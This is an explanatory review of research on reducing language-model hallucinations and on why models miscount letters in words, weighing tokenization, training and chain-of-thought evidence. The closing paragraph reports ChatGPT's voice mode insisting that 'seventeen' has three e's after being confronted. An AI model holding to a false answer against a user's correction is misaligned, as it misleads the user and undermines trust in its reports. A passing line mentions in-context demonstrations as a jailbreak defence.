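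Familiar wording therefore cannot make up for lost meaning, and it doesn't reliably help even when the prompt still makes sense. On the grammar task, a rival method that selects low-perplexity prompts from a large pool nearly halved Mistral 7B's perplexity, but accuracy fell from 61.8% to 43.4%. On another news task, plain paraphrasing more than doubled perplexity, but accuracy rose by four points. Low entropy seems to be a rough guide to good wording, but neither paper shows that it causes better results.

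A cleaner test of DecoPrompt would keep the false claim and the facts about the person fixed and vary only the neutral words around them. Researchers could then compare the lowest-entropy version with the highest-entropy one and a random one, using both true and false premises.

### Current models and the case for retraining

Current models still give false answers, at widely different rates. The testing company Artificial Analysis calculates a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model cannot answer correctly on which it guesses instead of admitting that it does not know. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates in October 2026 of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November.

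These percentages are shares of each model's failures, so they are higher than its overall error rate. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so an 11% rate means it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all the questions.

A developer can change the rate quickly and substantially by releasing a new model. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall in OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI may have changed the training, the way the model runs, or both, so the fall does not prove that retraining works better.

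The test also measures a different fault from the one DecoPrompt addresses. In a doctoral thesis on hallucination, Chuang distinguishes facts that a model never learned well from facts that it learned but fails to use. Chuang's decoding method, DoLa, compares predictions from different layers of a model to bring out facts that it learned but fails to use. DecoPrompt also depends on the model having learned the relevant facts. Rewording the question cannot supply missing knowledge, and without outside information the best response is "I don't know."

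Training is a natural place to address false output, because it may be part of the cause. Xu and Ma cite the concern that rewarding a model for answers it lacks the knowledge to give encourages it to make things up. They also describe training remedies, such as giving reliable sources more weight in pretraining and fine-tuning on small, carefully chosen sets of examples. A developer does this work once, whereas DecoPrompt needs a set of scored paraphrases before the model can begin each answer, and Look-back runs the model several extra times whenever it detects a likely repetition. Xu and Ma call DecoPrompt more cost-effective and controllable than retraining, but they did not compare it with any training method.

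The best argument for inference-time methods is flexibility. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that developers cannot easily revise a model's training after release, when new rules and risks keep appearing. Some inference-time methods also achieve large gains by using more computation to produce the answer. *Steering Generative AI on the Fly*, a University of Maryland thesis, reports up to 22% higher accuracy from dividing a fixed number of tokens among independent lines of reasoning than from using them all on one long line.

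All three of Xu's methods require access to a model's probabilities, although running several lines of reasoning does not, in principle, require it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. Customers of closed models therefore cannot use these methods, though they would benefit most from a remedy that works without retraining, since they cannot retrain the models. The methods are most useful to people running open models and to developers, who also have the option of retraining.

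## Why language models miscount letters, and whether reasoning helps

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, argued that asking a model to reason before it answers is the most reliable remedy for chatbots' notorious failure to count the r's in "strawberry". Anyone can do this, even without access to the model's weights or probabilities. The paper, which appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025, rejects three common explanations for the failure, all of which blame the way developers design or pretrain models. Xu and Ma reasoned that if any of these explanations were right, finished models would probably keep making the mistake. They concluded instead that models have the knowledge and skill to count letters but often fail to use them.

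That argument combines a claim about what causes the errors with a claim about whether users can avoid them. Even if the errors do come from pretraining, reasoning could still correct them.

### Four tasks and the 2024 scores

Xu and Ma drew 500 English words at random and asked four kinds of question about them. For "strawberry", the questions and answers would be:

- How many r's are in the word? Three.
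- Is "raw" part of the word? Yes. (With "rae" instead, no.)
- How many characters does it have? Ten.
- How many distinct characters does it have? Eight, because r appears three times.

They tested GPT-4o and eight small open models, all from 2024 or earlier. Accuracy, in percent:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting one letter | 82.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 to 60.8 |
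| Finding a substring | 87.4 | 58.2 | 50.3 to 73.0 |
| Word length | 92.0 | 74.6 | 26.0 to 64.4 |
| Distinct letters | 89.2 | 57.8 | 4.4 to 70.2 |

A program that always answered "1" would have beaten all eight open models at letter counting and come close to GPT-4o. The correct answers average 1.22 and are all whole numbers of at least 1, so at least 78% of them must be 1. Llama 3 must therefore have failed on many words that contain the letter only once.

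Xu and Ma also tried five rewordings of each question and concluded that phrasing was irrelevant to the failures, but their figures don't support this. All five raised GPT-4o's letter-counting score, one to 93.4%. On word length, a more detailed prompt written by Anthropic's model Claude raised Llama 3's score from 74.6% to 96.8%, while Claude's prompt for distinct letters cut GPT-4o's score from 89.2% to 52.8%. No style of rewording helped in every case, but a score from a single wording is a poor guide to what a model can do.

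### Whether tokens hide the letters

The most popular explanation is tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. If a model receives the start of "strawberry" as the single token "str", the input doesn't show that the token contains an r, so the model has to learn that during training.

To test this explanation, Xu and Ma put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters of each word and altered the words in ten other ways, such as shuffling them. They also made the tokenizer split each word into single letters. No alteration helped every model, and single-letter tokens left scores about the same or lower. Xu and Ma concluded that these results refuted the explanation.

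The models had learned to read word pieces and had rarely seen words as strings of single letters, so the test shows only that splitting a word into letters at test time doesn't fix the miscounting. A model trained on letters from the start might still count better. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) point to ByT5 and CANINE, two models that work without ordinary tokens and do better on letter-level tasks.

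Even the narrower result does not hold for every model. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) fed single letters to Llama 3.1 8B, and its letter-counting accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. But the same change lowered its score on CUTE, a broader test of spelling and letter manipulation, by 15.3 percentage points.

The best case for tokenization comes from Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They had GPT-4o mini count letters in random strings of a's and b's. Sometimes the string was unbroken, and sometimes quotation marks and commas forced each letter into its own token. The model either answered directly or wrote out a running count, a form of chain of thought. Accuracy in counting the a's, in percent:

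| String length | Unbroken, direct | Unbroken, reasoning | Separated, direct | Separated, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 30.1 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 20 to 30 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 81.6 |
| 30 to 40 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how transformers, the networks behind most language models, compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can update a count internally only a limited number of times before it produces a token. Writing the count down after each letter lets it read back the last number and add to it. But this works only if the model can identify the letters it is counting. If it miscounts the r's in "str", the total is wrong from the first step.

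In strings of more than 20 letters, separating the letters alone helped little and reasoning alone made counting worse, but combining them worked far better. The size of the effect varies by model. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.3% on short unbroken strings and 93.0% on short separated ones.

These results can be reconciled with Xu and Ma's. When Xu and Ma asked Llama 3 directly how many a's are in "confusable", it answered two, but when they asked it to reason, it split the word into letters, "c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e", and found one. A model can often spell an ordinary word from memory, but it has no remembered spelling for a random string. The tokenization explanation would therefore predict that reasoning helps, at least for familiar words.

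Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, fault both studies for inserting extra characters, which lengthens the input and makes it unlike the training text. They left words intact and measured how the words' properties correlated with correct answers across seven models. When counting a letter, models tended to do worse the more often it appeared (average correlation with correctness −0.31) and the longer the word was (−0.21), but the number of tokens had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.05). Tokenization mattered more when models had to find a letter's position. They were less accurate at this when the letter was in a long token.

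This is good evidence that the number of tokens in a word doesn't determine whether a model gets it wrong. It is weaker evidence about tokenization as a whole, because all seven models process text as tokens and may share a weakness that comparing words cannot reveal.

Larni and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In their tests of word length, accuracy without reasoning fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. But words with more tokens are usually longer, so length could explain much of the drop. Their comparison of English words with random strings of the same length is more convincing. Random strings break into smaller tokens, which expose more of the letters. They were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference, but another 172 comparisons showed none.

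Tokenization probably makes direct answers less reliable, but it is unclear by how much. A decisive test would be to train two models on the same text, one on letters and the other on tokens, and compare how well they count letters with and without reasoning.

### Too little practice or too many letters

Another explanation is that models are trained on too little data about the letters within words. Xu and Ma tested this with sentiment analysis, in which a model judges whether a film review is favorable or which emotion a tweet expresses. When they spelled the texts out letter by letter, accuracy dropped only slightly and stayed well above chance, so they concluded that the models could reason about characters without much training on them.

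But a model can judge sentiment by reassembling "t-e-r-r-i-b-l-e" into a familiar word and responding to its meaning, without keeping track of any letter. Counting requires the opposite skill, taking a familiar word apart. Zheng and colleagues found that models are often good at reassembling words. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance when it received all its input as single letters.

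Xu and Ma's training experiment also counts against their conclusion. Training Llama 3 on ten thousand examples of letter counting doubled its score on that task, which suggests that too little training on it was part of the problem.

Xu and Ma had stronger evidence on the number of distinct letters. Gilad Yehudai and four co-authors had argued in 2024 that a transformer's ability to count is limited by the size of its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens), and that more distinct letters make counting harder. Xu and Ma tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on sets of words with the same length but different numbers of distinct letters, and on sets with the same number of distinct letters but different lengths. The number of distinct letters had no clear effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell as words grew beyond ten letters.

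That rules out the number of distinct letters as the main reason for mistakes on ordinary words. It doesn't test the mathematical limit, because an English word has at most 26 distinct letters and embeddings typically contain thousands of numbers.

### What models store about letters

If models encode more information about letters than their answers show, that information should be detectable in their activations. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 12 small models. The models had to give the count as the next token, without reasoning first, and the correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

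Yet a simple classifier (a probe) could predict the correct count from activations in the early and middle layers. The researchers then copied activations from one prompt into another to see which parts of the model changed the answer. Some of the last layers lowered the probability of the correct count. These findings favor Xu and Ma's view that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it.

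The probe results need more caution because a probe may pick up something that only correlates with the count, such as word length. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, note that Datta's team ran no control tasks to rule this out. In their own study of 16 open models, probes for counts did no better than predictions from such shortcuts. When the researchers chose examples in which the shortcuts were uninformative, the probes picked up a small signal for the number of distinct letters.

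All 16 models stored a word's first, last and most frequent letters, even when the prompt was not about those letters, so models do have some information about the letters inside tokens. It is less certain that they also have a final count and then suppress it.

### Reasoning, fine-tuning and demonstrations compared

Xu and Ma tested four ways of getting a model to reason. Plain chain of thought has it work through the problem once. Self-refinement has it criticize and revise its answer, and tree of thoughts has it explore several lines of reasoning in branches. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought, five in most of the experiments, and takes the most common answer. If each chain is independently right with probability p, the chance that at least three of five are right is

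Σₖ₌₃⁵ C(5, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains out of five. With p at 0.7, the result is about 0.84.

All four methods did much better than answering directly, and GPT-4o came close to 100% on every task. Self-consistency was the most dependable across models. Sampling more reasoning chains brought no clear gain, perhaps because a model that misspells a word once tends to misspell it again, so the chains are not independent.

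Fine-tuning was much less reliable. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on one task at a time and tested it on all four. Accuracy, in percent:

| Trained on | Counting one letter | Finding a substring | Word length | Distinct letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 34.6 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 57.8 |
| Counting one letter | 70.4 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 35.0 |
| Finding a substring | 30.6 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 31.4 |
| Word length | 28.2 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 22.8 |
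| Distinct letters | 45.0 | 56.4 | 39.4 | 87.2 |

Training on letter counting doubled the score on that task to 70.4%, but lowered the score on counting distinct letters by 22.8 points. Always answering "1" would still score higher than 70.4% on letter counting. Scores on general benchmarks mostly fell too, usually by a few points.

The training answers themselves contained step-by-step reasoning, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate fine-tuning from reasoning. Training on one narrow task failed, and Xu and Ma did not try training on a mix of the four tasks. Broader training can do better. *StringLLM* (2024) reports that fine-tuning three small models on string problems raised their accuracy by 39 to 57 points on average when they answered by writing programs. Their average scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points.

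In-context demonstrations, which had worked well as a jailbreak defence for Llama 2, gave mixed results here. Four or eight worked examples helped the open models count a single letter, but hurt GPT-4o and most of the open models when the task was to count substrings or distinct letters.

Models specialized in mathematics did no better than general ones, and neither did models specialized in code when asked in plain English. When asked to write a Python program instead, the code models solved the tasks perfectly. If a model can run code, this is a better remedy than reasoning because the program processes the actual letters.

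### Since models began to reason first

Xu and Ma called for training models to reason before responding, an approach they saw in OpenAI's o1, which was announced shortly before their paper. Models trained this way have since become common, and they count much better.

In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. When the task was to count how often an item appears in a text, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.4% and 98.9%, while people scored 89.1%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason first by default, scored 58.2%. These models differ in other ways, but asking o1-mini for a chain of thought also raised its average across the benchmark from 24.6% to 37.3%. The weaker Doubao-lite gained only 0.1 points.

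Over all ten tasks, o3 averaged 65.6% and people 89.2%. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "tokenizer blindness". This explanation is plausible for counting the parts of words, where o3 scored 75.5% and people 98.2%, although the task mixes English letters with components of Chinese characters and Korean syllables. The explanation is less plausible for recognizing characters drawn as grids of dots, a task that also tests knowledge of shapes. In English alone, the gap was small (86.7% for o3 and 91.5% for people).

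Reasoning still doesn't always help. Larni and colleagues tested recent open models of up to 32 billion parameters, some of them both with and without reasoning. On word length, accuracy for words of six or more tokens was 75% with reasoning and 46.2% without. On recognizing palindromes, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt contained four. The best model scored only 6.75% on extracting the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words.

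Larni's team did not test the largest commercial models, and the evidence on them is mostly anecdotal. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), leading models answered the strawberry question correctly in November 2025 but still made mistakes with misspelled variants and made-up words. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained models on the question, so a correct answer is now weak evidence that a model can count letters. Its examples are screenshots selected from a few attempts to make the models fail, and they do not provide an error rate.

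Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a more recent failure. In a September 2026 video, ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's instead of four, even after spelling the word correctly. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to more powerful models but had not done so. The spelling came after the first answer, so it was not used to work out that count.
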